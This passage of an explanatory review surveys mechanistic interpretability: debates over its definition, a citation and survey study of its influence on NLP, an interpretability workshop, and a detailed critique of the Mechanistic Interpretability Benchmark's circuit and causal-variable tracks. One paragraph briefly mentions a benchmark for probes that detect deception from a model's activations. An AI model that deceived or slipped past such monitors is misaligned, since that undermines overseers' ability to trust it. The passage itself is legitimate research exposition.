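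The revised survey also lists criteria for a good mediator: it should be *sparse* (use little of the network), *general* (hold across a wide range of data), *selective* (explain little besides the target behaviour) and *faithful* to the model. Probing researchers already use "selectivity" for the result of a control task, so the survey, which tries to unify the field, gives an established NLP term a second meaning.

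Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reject a definition based on loose associations. They require explanations to have four properties:

- *Model-level*: they explain the network on its own, apart from the larger system around it.
- *Ontic*: they refer to things that actually exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they show how one step brings about the next.
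- *Falsifiable*: an experiment could prove them wrong.

A probing study without an intervention does not meet the third requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that work outside their definition can still be useful. Their definition gives researchers a clear standard for judging explanations, but it would exclude much of what people present as mechanistic interpretability, so it works better as a recommendation than as a description.

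In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise define the field by its search for underlying mechanisms and want philosophers to help clarify its concepts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

People still use the term broadly. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, one participant asked whether people apply it to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and called this "perverse" if so. Someone replied that they do and linked to the posters from that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. This evidence is anecdotal, but it casts doubt on the claim in *Unboxing the Black Box* that academics have not widely adopted the term.

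### Does safety set the field apart?

One could instead define mechanistic interpretability by its aims, since many of its researchers entered the field because they feared an AI catastrophe. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and evaluates methods partly by that standard.

But its own history of the field includes work with no such purpose, such as Geoffrey Hinton's studies of learned representations in 1986 and Jeffrey Elman's analysis of a recurrent network in 1991. The review also discusses a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on what simple networks can't compute. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers also care about the social effects of their work, so concern for safety does not clearly divide the communities.

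Researchers' aims are an even worse guide to their methods. At the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), Avi Parrack, Carlo Leonardo Attubato and Stefan Heimersheim presented a benchmark for deception probes, which are classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The work uses probing for a safety purpose, so a definition of "mechanistic" based on aims would include it, while one based on causes would require an intervention.

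AI safety may matter more to the field's future than to how the field is defined. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people concerned about AI risk doubt that interpretability will help. If that view prevailed, funding could shrink and many mechanistic researchers might leave, while others would continue for scientific reasons.

The people involved have become harder to sort into two groups. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research with David Bau, Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva. Saphra and Geva wrote the 2026 review with Yanai Elazar of Bar-Ilan, Adi Simhi of the Technion and others. They write that previously scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term. That is more optimistic than Saphra's position in 2024, although they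 don't measure the convergence either.

### Measuring influence on NLP

A separate criticism of interpretability is that other researchers rarely use its results. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024, with Geva as senior author) tested this for NLP. They studied "interpretability and analysis", the name of a track at the main NLP conferences, and defined it broadly as work that seeks a deeper understanding of the behavior or inner workings of NLP systems.

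They collected every paper from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023, then added the papers these cite and the papers that cite them, which made a network of 185,384 papers. They took each original paper's track from conference records and used a classifier to predict the others' tracks from titles and abstracts. Interpretability grew from 90 papers at the two conferences in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the tracks they compared.

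A few famous papers can dominate a citation count, so Mosbach and colleagues used the *citation success index*, the probability that a random paper from one track has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better against interpretability that year.

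Most citations to interpretability papers came from other tracks, but this was also common elsewhere in NLP. Interpretability papers also often connected separate parts of the citation network. Mosbach and colleagues measured this with *betweenness centrality*, which is higher for papers that lie on many of the shortest citation paths between other papers. Interpretability had the second-highest median score, behind large language models.

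The classifier makes these results less certain. Its overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1. When judging only whether a paper was about interpretability, it was right 78.1% of the time on one test set and 87.8% on another. If it missed many interpretability papers, some citations counted as coming from outside the field actually came from within it. Mosbach and colleagues checked their findings using only papers whose tracks they knew.

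Citations often show only that an author knows of a paper, so they also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024. Of these, 61% did not work on interpretability. Respondents reported the following effects on their own work:

| Effect | Work on interpretability | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can and can't do | 77% | 65% |
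| Helps them explain their results | 64% | 59% |

Only nine respondents said interpretability research did not affect their work. Most thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible. They considered it most useful for research on bias and reasoning, while 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models.

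People who worked on interpretability or read more of it rated its effect on progress lower than others did, possibly because they know its weaknesses better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that outsiders may also read mainly the best-known papers, which would give them a more favourable impression of the average paper.

The sample probably favours interpretability, because the researchers advertised partly through their own networks and people with no interest in the topic had less reason to answer. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents, while only five were full professors and one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The survey is therefore better evidence of what interested academics think than of how companies use interpretability findings.

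Mosbach and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of use in 456 papers from other areas that, according to the Semantic Scholar database, had drawn heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods, including ways to reduce bias. This disproves the claim that interpretability never leads to better systems, but it does not show how often that happens, because the sample included only papers that had already drawn heavily on interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work.

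None of this measures influence between the two communities. The original set of papers left out BlackboxNLP, machine learning conferences, and the blogs and forums where mechanistic researchers published much of their early work. It also included analyses that did not examine a model's internals, so high citation counts do not necessarily reflect interest in probes or circuits. Mosbach and colleagues' discussion of influential papers suggests some exchange, since it includes Wang and colleagues' circuit study and Anthropic's work describing the "residual stream", a Transformer's running state.

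Of those who answered the survey question about what was missing, a quarter wanted a more unified understanding and a tenth mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods. Mosbach and colleagues recommended standardised, robust methods and work that is more *actionable*, meaning that people can use its findings to build or use systems differently.

### A meeting place outside NLP

The first Workshop on Actionable Interpretability took place at ICML on 19 July 2025. It invited papers on practical uses of interpretability and on comparisons with alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. A second edition will take place on 9 October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models, in San Francisco. Four of its seven organisers work at Israeli universities: Tal Haklay, Hadas Orgad and Anja Reusch at the Technion, and Geva at Tel Aviv University (Workshop on Actionable Interpretability,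 2026). The others are Ian Tenney of Google DeepMind, Marius Mosbach and Sarah Wiegreffe.

Mueller and colleagues, including Haklay, Orgad, Reusch and Wiegreffe, presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a poster at the 2025 workshop. The benchmark favours methods that recover causal pathways or variables. The invited talks included Schwettmann's *AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems* (2025) and Kim's *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism* (2025). Emma Bortz presented tools for working with the internals of large models in *Actionable Interpretability with NDIF and NNsight* (2025). An audience at a machine learning conference saw a benchmark by researchers from both communities alongside probes, tools and safety research.

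According to one participant's account, *is interpretability for control or for science*, someone asked the closing panel how to interest researchers in other fields, given that they often find interpretability of little use. One panellist joked that there was no need to convince anyone.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper based partly on discussions at the workshop, gives a more demanding answer. A successful method should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings, and have the intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities. Any explanations should be useful to the people they are for. The companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), proposes judging research by the decisions and improvements it makes possible outside the field.

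A finding can be mechanistic in the strictest sense and still fall short of this standard. Wang and colleagues' circuit gives a causal account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name, but a developer gains little from it when the model already gets the name right. Several people in Mosbach and colleagues' survey, one of whom wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," would object to judging the circuit this way because they value interpretability as a science in its own right.

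## How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares ways to find circuits

Until 2025, researchers with a new way to find circuits usually tested it on one or two tasks in one or two models, and each group chose its own measure of success. Syed and colleagues, for example, tested edge attribution patching against circuits people had found largely by hand. Others disabled everything outside a circuit and checked how well the circuit still did the task. Nobody could compare results from different tests, so it was unclear whether the newer methods were better. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to find out.

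The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark appeared at ICML in July 2025. Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger were joint first authors, and Belinkov was the last of the 23 authors, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher. In the ICML version, Dana Arad, Tal Haklay, Yaniv Nikankin, Hadas Orgad, Anja Reusch and Martin Tutek also listed the Technion as their affiliation. The project page lists it for Mueller too. Iván Arcuschin and Rohan Gupta had previously built InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits, and Neel Nanda commented on early ideas. The money came both from academic funders such as the European Research Council and from Open Philanthropy and other funders interested in AI safety.

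MIB has two tracks. In the *circuit localisation* track, researchers look for the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In the *causal variable localisation* track, they look for where a model represents a particular concept.

### Tasks, models and hidden tests

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied heavily and two that they had barely touched. The unfamiliar ones test whether methods have improved beyond the well-studied tasks. The table shows how often each model gives the right answer when it writes its own continuation:

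| Task | Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Gemma-2 (2 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | GPT-2 small (0.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 71% | 83% | 99% | 92% |
| Addition of numbers with up to two digits | 96% | 65% | 37% | 0% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 43% | 29% | 10% |
| Multiple choice about an object's colour | 92% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| School science, easy | 93% | 79% | 73% | 3% |
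| School science, hard | 79% | 59% | 58% | 3% |

The colour questions contain their own answers. A typical one states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and offers four lettered choices. These questions therefore test the skill of answering multiple-choice questions separately from knowledge of the subject. The science questions, which come from an existing test called the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, require both the skill and the knowledge.

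A circuit for a task that the model can't do would explain very little, so the benchmark has an accuracy cut-off, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) give as 75% in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Llama-3.1 falls slightly short of it on the Mary-and-John task, but gets every sentence right if only the two names count as possible answers. Mueller and colleagues left out arithmetic for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 because these models split numbers into single digits, and the benchmark's score compares two possible next tokens (the units of text that a model predicts). That leaves 11 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task. Four of them use the Mary-and-John task.

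Mueller and colleagues paired each input with fixed counterfactual inputs because the choice of counterfactual can change which components look important. For the Mary-and-John task, the circuit track uses the version in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". For arithmetic, the baseline comparisons mostly use a problem with different numbers.

The data for each task come in four parts: one for finding circuits, one for tuning the method, a public test set and a private test set. In the Mary-and-John data, no two parts share a name, an object or a place, so a method can't do well on the private set by finding components that respond to particular names. Each test set has 1,000 examples for this task but only 50 for the colour questions.

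To appear on the public leaderboard, researchers upload either importance scores for every component or connection, or nine circuits of different sizes, and the organisers' system evaluates them on the private set. The leaderboard shows each method's plain average and a normalised average, calculated after passing every score through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so that no single task dominates. Where zero is the best score, the sigmoid makes very different methods look similar, because it turns a perfect 0 into 0.50 and a typical random circuit's 0.75 into 0.68.

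### Scoring a single circuit

*Shared Task*, BlackboxNLP's web page for the competition built on the benchmark, divides circuit discovery into three steps. The researcher scores every component or connection for importance, disables all but the most important ones, and tests what the remaining circuit does. In MIB, the components (*nodes*) are usually attention heads and feed-forward layers. To disable a connection (*edge*), the researcher gives it the value it would carry on the counterfactual input.

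The score for one circuit is its faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

- *N* is the full model.
- *C* is the circuit, with everything outside it set to counterfactual values.
- ∅ is the empty circuit, in which everything has its counterfactual value.
- *m* is the difference in logits between the right answer to the original input and the right answer to the counterfactual, here the lead of "Mary" over "John".

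In an invented example, the full model prefers "Mary" by 3.5 logits. The empty circuit in effect reads the counterfactual sentence and prefers "John" by 3.5 logits, so *m*(∅) = −3.5. If a circuit prefers "Mary" by 2.1 logits, its faithfulness is

(2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8

A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's behaviour, and 1 means that it favours "Mary" as strongly as the full model. In this example, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 favours neither name, and one with 0.4 still favours "John". A circuit can therefore recover a sizeable share of the model's behaviour by this measure and still give the wrong answer.

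Wang and colleagues had measured faithfulness as the difference between the model's lead and the circuit's. Mueller and colleagues preferred the ratio, which Marks and colleagues had used, because its values of 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every task. They followed Zhang and Nanda's advice to use the difference in logits, but don't claim it is the only reasonable choice.

### Two scores for a method

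Most methods rank edges, and the user decides how many to keep. Comparing methods at only one circuit size could favour those that happen to do well at that size. Mueller and colleagues therefore use each method to produce circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges, add the full model as a tenth point, and plot faithfulness against size.

The benchmark computes two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some wanted to find the parts of a model that help it do the task, while others wanted every part that affects the task, including parts that make the model worse at it. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the model's score for the correct name. These heads belong in the circuit only if the goal is to find every part that affects the task.

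The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) serves the first purpose, and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) the second. If *C*ₖ is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges,

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and zero is best. Arad and colleagues recommend CMD to researchers who want to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

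Both areas are approximations from a few points. The *trapezoidal rule* joins neighbouring points with straight lines, so each stretch contributes its width times the average of the values at its two ends. Suppose, in an invented example, that a method's circuits have these scores:

| Proportion of edges | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
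| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The three stretches have widths of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.945

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.145

If the curve had stayed below 1 throughout, the two scores would have added up to exactly 1, and either could have been calculated from the other. Reporting both adds information only when some circuit takes the curve above 1.

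In the Mary-and-John example, the circuit with half of the edges has a faithfulness of 1.1. Its logit for "Mary" is 4.2 higher than its logit for "John", compared with 3.5 higher in the full model, because the circuit leaves out edges that push the output towards "John". If circuits exceed a faithfulness of 1 at enough sizes, the area under the curve also exceeds 1, and the formula sets no upper limit. The highest CPR in the ICML version is 3.20, for Gemma-2 on the Mary-and-John task. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so the smaller circuits must average about 3.9. This almost fourfold exaggeration of the model's behaviour counts as success under CPR but would be a bad failure under CMD.

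The same method nevertheless has a CMD of 0.04 on that task, which is close to perfect. The two scores come from different circuits. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD they keep those with the largest absolute values. If five edges have scores of 5, −4, 3, −1 and 0.5, a circuit of three contains 5, 3 and 0.5 for CPR but 5, −4 and 3 for CMD. A method can therefore score very well on both metrics without finding a single circuit that does.

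### Counting edges fairly

Some methods choose edges, others choose whole components, and still others choose single *neurons*, which in MIB means any one of the numbers in a component's output. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues count everything in edges. A component costs as much as all of its outgoing edges. Part of a component costs a matching fraction:

|*C*| = Σ |*N*ᵤ ∩ *N*_C| / |*N*ᵤ|

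The sum runs over all edges in the circuit. For an edge that starts at component *u*, *N*ᵤ is the set of neurons in *u*, and *N*_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. For example, if a component has 200 outgoing edges and 1,000 neurons, keeping the whole component counts as 200 edges, and keeping only 250 of its neurons counts as 50. The researcher then divides the total by the number of edges in the model.

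The rule is reasonable, but it makes each component take up much of the circuit's size limit. If only three of a component's 200 edges are needed, an edge-level method can include just those three, while a component-level method has to count all 200. At the smallest sizes, a single component can exceed the limit, which leaves the circuit empty. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran their component-level methods on neurons instead.

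### The methods

All the methods give each edge or neuron an importance score, but they get it in different ways:

| Method | How it scores an edge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | replaces the edge's value with the counterfactual one and measures the change in *m* | a run of the model for every edge |
| Edge attribution patching | estimates that change from a single gradient | a few runs in total |
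| Integrated gradients | averages several gradients between the counterfactual and the original | more runs, but still few |
| Learned masks | trains a number for each edge that says whether to keep it | a lot of memory |
| Information flow routes | compares the output of one component with the input of the next | no counterfactual runs |
| Random | draws a number between −1 and 1 | none |

The integrated-gradients version replaces the single slope of plain attribution patching with an average:

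estimated effect = (*a* − *a*′) × average of ∂*m*/∂*a* at *Z* points between *a*′ and *a*

Here *a* is the original activation, *a*′ is the counterfactual one, and *Z* is 5 in MIB. Suppose the activation rises by 2 and the slopes at the five points are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, because the effect levels off. The average slope is 1.4, so the estimated effect is 2.8. Using only the gradient at the original activation, 0.5, would give 1.0 and badly underestimate the edge's effect.

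MIB includes two variants. One changes the model's input embeddings step by step and lets the network compute everything else, so five passes cover all layers. The other changes the activations directly, one layer at a time, so it needs about 60 passes for a model with 12 layers.

For learned masks, Mueller and colleagues used *uniform gradient sampling*, which estimates the probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. During training, the method keeps some edges intact, disables others, and partly disables a few. With θ = 0.9, an edge is intact 85.5% of the time, partly disabled 9% of the time, and disabled 5.5% of the time. Training adjusts the probabilities to keep the model's predictions close to the original with as few edges as possible. Because many edges change at once, the method can learn how they work together, which exact patching can't do.

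Information flow routes is a method that infers that one component feeds another when the output of the first closely resembles the input of the second, so its scores are not causal. Ranking these scores across the whole model doesn't work because they are shares of each component's input and always add up to 1. Mueller and colleagues instead built these circuits backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that connected to the circuit so far.

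While searching for a circuit, the researchers tried replacing disabled edges with counterfactual values, the average activation, and *optimal ablation*, a constant that they trained to do as little damage to the model as possible.

### Which methods did best

Only three of the 11 combinations were small enough for exact patching and learned masks. These are the results on the public test sets, with CMD first and CPR second:

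| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 |
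| Learned masks | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.38 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.77 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients on the inputs is the best method overall. Its average CPR over all 11 combinations is 1.56, clearly better than the 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. The evidence from CMD is much weaker. The averages are 0.068 for integrated gradients and 0.075 for plain attribution patching, which would be slightly ahead if Qwen-2.5 on the Mary-and-John task were excluded. On Llama-3.1, plain attribution patching also has the lower CMD on the colour questions (0.09 against 0.14) and the hard science questions (0.18 against 0.22).

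On several tasks the leading methods are too close to rank. All three edge attribution methods have a CMD of 0.01 for Llama-3.1 on the Mary-and-John task, and none has more than 0.01 on arithmetic. A difference of 0.02 on a test with 50 colour questions may also be due to chance. Mueller and colleagues averaged the results for random circuits over three seeds but gave no error bars for the other methods.

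Learned masks did well on CMD but never scored far above 1 on CPR. This is expected, because their training rewards circuits for matching the full model rather than outperforming it.

Neuron-level circuits had poor CMD scores throughout, probably because of how much each component adds to the measured circuit size. Mueller and colleagues go too far in writing that these circuits "underperform on all metrics". On the colour questions, attribution patching of neurons with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any method for both Gemma-2 (1.71) and Llama-3.1 (1.87), while the best edge-level method reaches only 1.05 on Llama-3.1. They also describe information flow routes as significantly better than random, but the CMD of these circuits is worse than that of random circuits on three of the 11 combinations.

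### Why exact patching can lose to its own approximation

Exact patching comes first for GPT-2 small, but for Qwen-2.5 its CMD of 0.49 is much worse than attribution patching's. The Qwen-2.5 result is surprising because attribution patching is an approximation of exact patching, so one would expect it to do no better.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching doesn't come first. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its scores noisier. It also tests each edge while all the others are intact, whereas a circuit is what remains after thousands of edges are removed together. An edge can look useless when tested alone because another edge makes up for its loss. However, they point out that learned masks account for many edges together and still don't come first.

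Results from a fifth model support the idea that something besides noise is involved. Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a small Transformer, with six layers of four heads, to solve the Mary-and-John task using a circuit they had specified. They then scored each method's ranking of edges against the true circuit, using the same area under a curve as Syed and colleagues, on which a random ranking would score about 0.5. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73 and exact patching 0.28. Noise alone should pull a score towards 0.5, so a score well below that suggests a systematic error. With only one model of this kind, it is hard to tell what the error is.

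Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identified one way in which edges hide each other's effects. An attention head divides its attention among earlier words, and the shares always add up to 1. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two words that each supply a value of 1, and ignores a third word that supplies a value of 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If a researcher blocks only one of the first two words, the other gets all the attention and the output is still 1. If the researcher blocks both, the attention moves to the third word and the output drops to 0.

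Neither word seems to matter when tested separately. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers, where neither seems responsible because either shot would have killed the prisoner. They proved that the gradient with respect to the attention scores is nearly zero in such cases, so attribution patching misses them too. This happened on every input in their experiments, with an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and the data.

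Their method, *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM), changes the backward pass of edge attribution patching in three places:

1. It spreads attention more evenly before computing the gradient, so that words which cover for each other no longer cancel out.
2. It treats the model's normalisation steps as constants. Otherwise, removing one component makes the model scale up the rest, which hides part of the loss.
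3. It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two quantities are 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to 0 removes exactly 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is 360 because it counts the input twice.

GIM averages a CPR of 2.13 on the public test sets, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients on the inputs, and beats it on all 11 combinations. Jing Huang of Stanford worked on both GIM and the benchmark. Edin and colleagues admit that their first correction assumes every change affects all the interacting words at once, which won't always be true. Still, the result is good evidence that testing one edge at a time makes a method worse at finding circuits.

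### Does the scoring favour some methods?

Circuits that Mueller and colleagues found with counterfactual values scored better than those they found with averages or optimal ablation. On GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal ablation. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to score every circuit, so methods that search with them have an obvious advantage. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this result.

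The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives two reasons for using counterfactual values. These values keep each component to values it takes on real inputs, and they isolate exactly the difference between the two sentences, which is what the task is about. Both are good reasons to score circuits this way, but neither shows that the circuits are closer to what the model does under other conditions.

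The small model with the known circuit offers a partial check, since its score depends on which edges a method ranks highly and not on how the other edges are disabled. Counterfactual values have no advantage there. Edge attribution patching scores 0.78 with averages, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual values. These differences are small and come from a single artificial model, so they don't show that averages are better, but they suggest that much of the large gap in CMD comes from disabling edges the same way the test does.

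Small circuits also count for surprisingly little in the score. People usually want a circuit with few edges because they can study it in detail, and Mueller and colleagues meant to reward methods that capture a behaviour with as few edges as possible. But both integrals run over the proportion of edges on a linear scale, so wider ranges of circuit size get more weight. Under the trapezoidal rule, the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges determine 60% of the score. All the circuits with 10% or less together determine about 15%, and the full model, which is the same for every method, determines the rest.

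A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CPR of 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25, the same as random circuits get on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1. Another method could fail completely with 2% of the edges, succeed perfectly from 5% on, and receive a CMD of 0.035, nearly the same as the 0.03 that several methods have on GPT-2 small. The summary score therefore doesn't show whether a method finds circuits small enough to read. Plotting the curve at each size would, and so would an integral over the logarithm of the size, which would give the step from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the step from 10% to 100%.

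Neither score measures completeness, one of the criteria Wang and colleagues set for a circuit. A circuit can reproduce the model's preference and still lack a backup component that the model would use in other circumstances. Some researchers test for this by disabling the circuit and checking that the rest of the model fails. Mueller and colleagues rejected that test because it is easy to break a model without finding every relevant part. Only the score for the small model with the known circuit takes completeness into account.

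The benchmark is also limited by the size of its models, the largest of which has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. For the larger models, learned masks did not fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor, and Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would have run for more than a week. They could compare only the gradient methods, information flow routes and random circuits on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. The finding that learned masks are among the best methods therefore comes only from GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 and the artificial model.

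Every task also has a one-token answer, because *m* compares two possible next tokens. The scores don't measure how well a method would find the circuit behind a paragraph of reasoning.

The private test sets mostly confirm the public results. The main exception is Llama-3.1 on the difficult science questions, where the CPR of integrated gradients on the inputs falls from 0.98 to 0.31 and that of edge attribution patching from 0.82 to 0.26, almost the level of random circuits. Their CMD scores barely change. Both sets contain 586 questions from the same collection, so a difference in difficulty probably didn't cause the drop. These CPR scores deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

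### What later researchers did with the two scores

In their summary for a general audience, Mueller and colleagues wrote that newer methods tend to do better across models and tasks, which they took as evidence of real progress. GIM and the entries in the 2025 competition have since added to that evidence by improving on several of the original scores.

In 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied another gradient-based method, RelP, to the same track. RelP also changes how gradients pass through the model. According to the paper, it has the lowest CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second-lowest on the other two, averaged over three runs. The figures for the older methods come directly from the MIB paper. Without fixed tasks, counterfactuals and metrics, the researchers would have had to rerun every older method.

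The split into two scores has been less successful in settling what "faithful" means. Edin and colleagues claim that GIM is more faithful than other methods, and support this with CPR. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, GIM does about as well as integrated gradients. They suggest this is because GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which improves its CPR score but not its CMD score, since the circuits for CMD use absolute values and ignore the sign. By MIB's definitions, GIM is better at finding the parts of a model that help with a task, but only about as good as integrated gradients at finding a circuit that behaves like the model.

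## How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares ways to find causal variables

A circuit shows which components a model uses for a task, but not what information they hold. For example, a researcher may know which components a model uses to add 17 and 25 without knowing whether any of them holds the carried 1. MIB's causal variable track compares methods for finding variables like this inside a model. It uses most of the same tasks and models as the circuit track and has its own leaderboard.

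### Matching an algorithm to a network

The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm. For adding two-digit numbers, Mueller and colleagues chose the method that children learn at school:

1. Add the ones digits and write down the last digit of the result.
2. Set the carry to 1 if the result is ten or more, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Add the tens digits and the carry.

For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.

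Suppose someone runs the algorithm on the base input, 17 + 25, but sets the carry to 0, its value for the counterfactual input 30 + 47. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, the ones digit is still 2, and the answer changes from 42 to 32.

If the model adds in the same way, some part of its activations should hold the carry. To test a candidate part, the researcher runs the model on both sums, replaces that part's value in the base run with its value from the counterfactual run, and reads the new answer. An answer of 32 supports the hypothesis. If the model still answers 42, it does not get the carry from this part. If it answers 77, the swap has transferred the whole sum and not just the carry.

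An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as intervening on the part of the network paired with it. This pairing is called the *alignment*. As in the 2020 test of BERT on negation, the intervention replaces a variable's value on a base input with its value on a counterfactual input. The algorithm and the network should then give the same output for every such pair of inputs.

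Real networks rarely pass for every pair of inputs, so researchers report how often they do. This is the *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (pairs with matching outputs) / (all pairs tested)

If the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts on 650 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 65%.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. MIB tests less than that, because it scores one variable at a time on a limited set of pairs. A high score for the carry would not show that the model follows the rest of the school method. Mueller and colleagues also discard every pair on which the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong, so the scores only describe how the model reaches correct answers.

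### Why the variable may not be in a neuron

The first interchange interventions swapped whole vectors, and later ones swapped sets of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can miss a variable that is there. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

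*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) exceeds this threshold, with a sum of 1.88, so the network is always right.

We can test whether *h*₁ holds the first input by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the counterfactual. If it does, replacing the base's *h*₁ with the counterfactual's should change the answer to "true", just as changing the first input from 0 to 1 would. The swap raises *h*₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but *h*₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network still answers "false". The test fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs.

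The network's weights have in effect rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back separates them again:

*y*₁ = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *x*₁

*y*₂ = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂ = *x*₂

If the researcher swaps *y*₁ and then undoes the rotation, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network encodes the first input in a direction that runs across both neurons.

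*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training:

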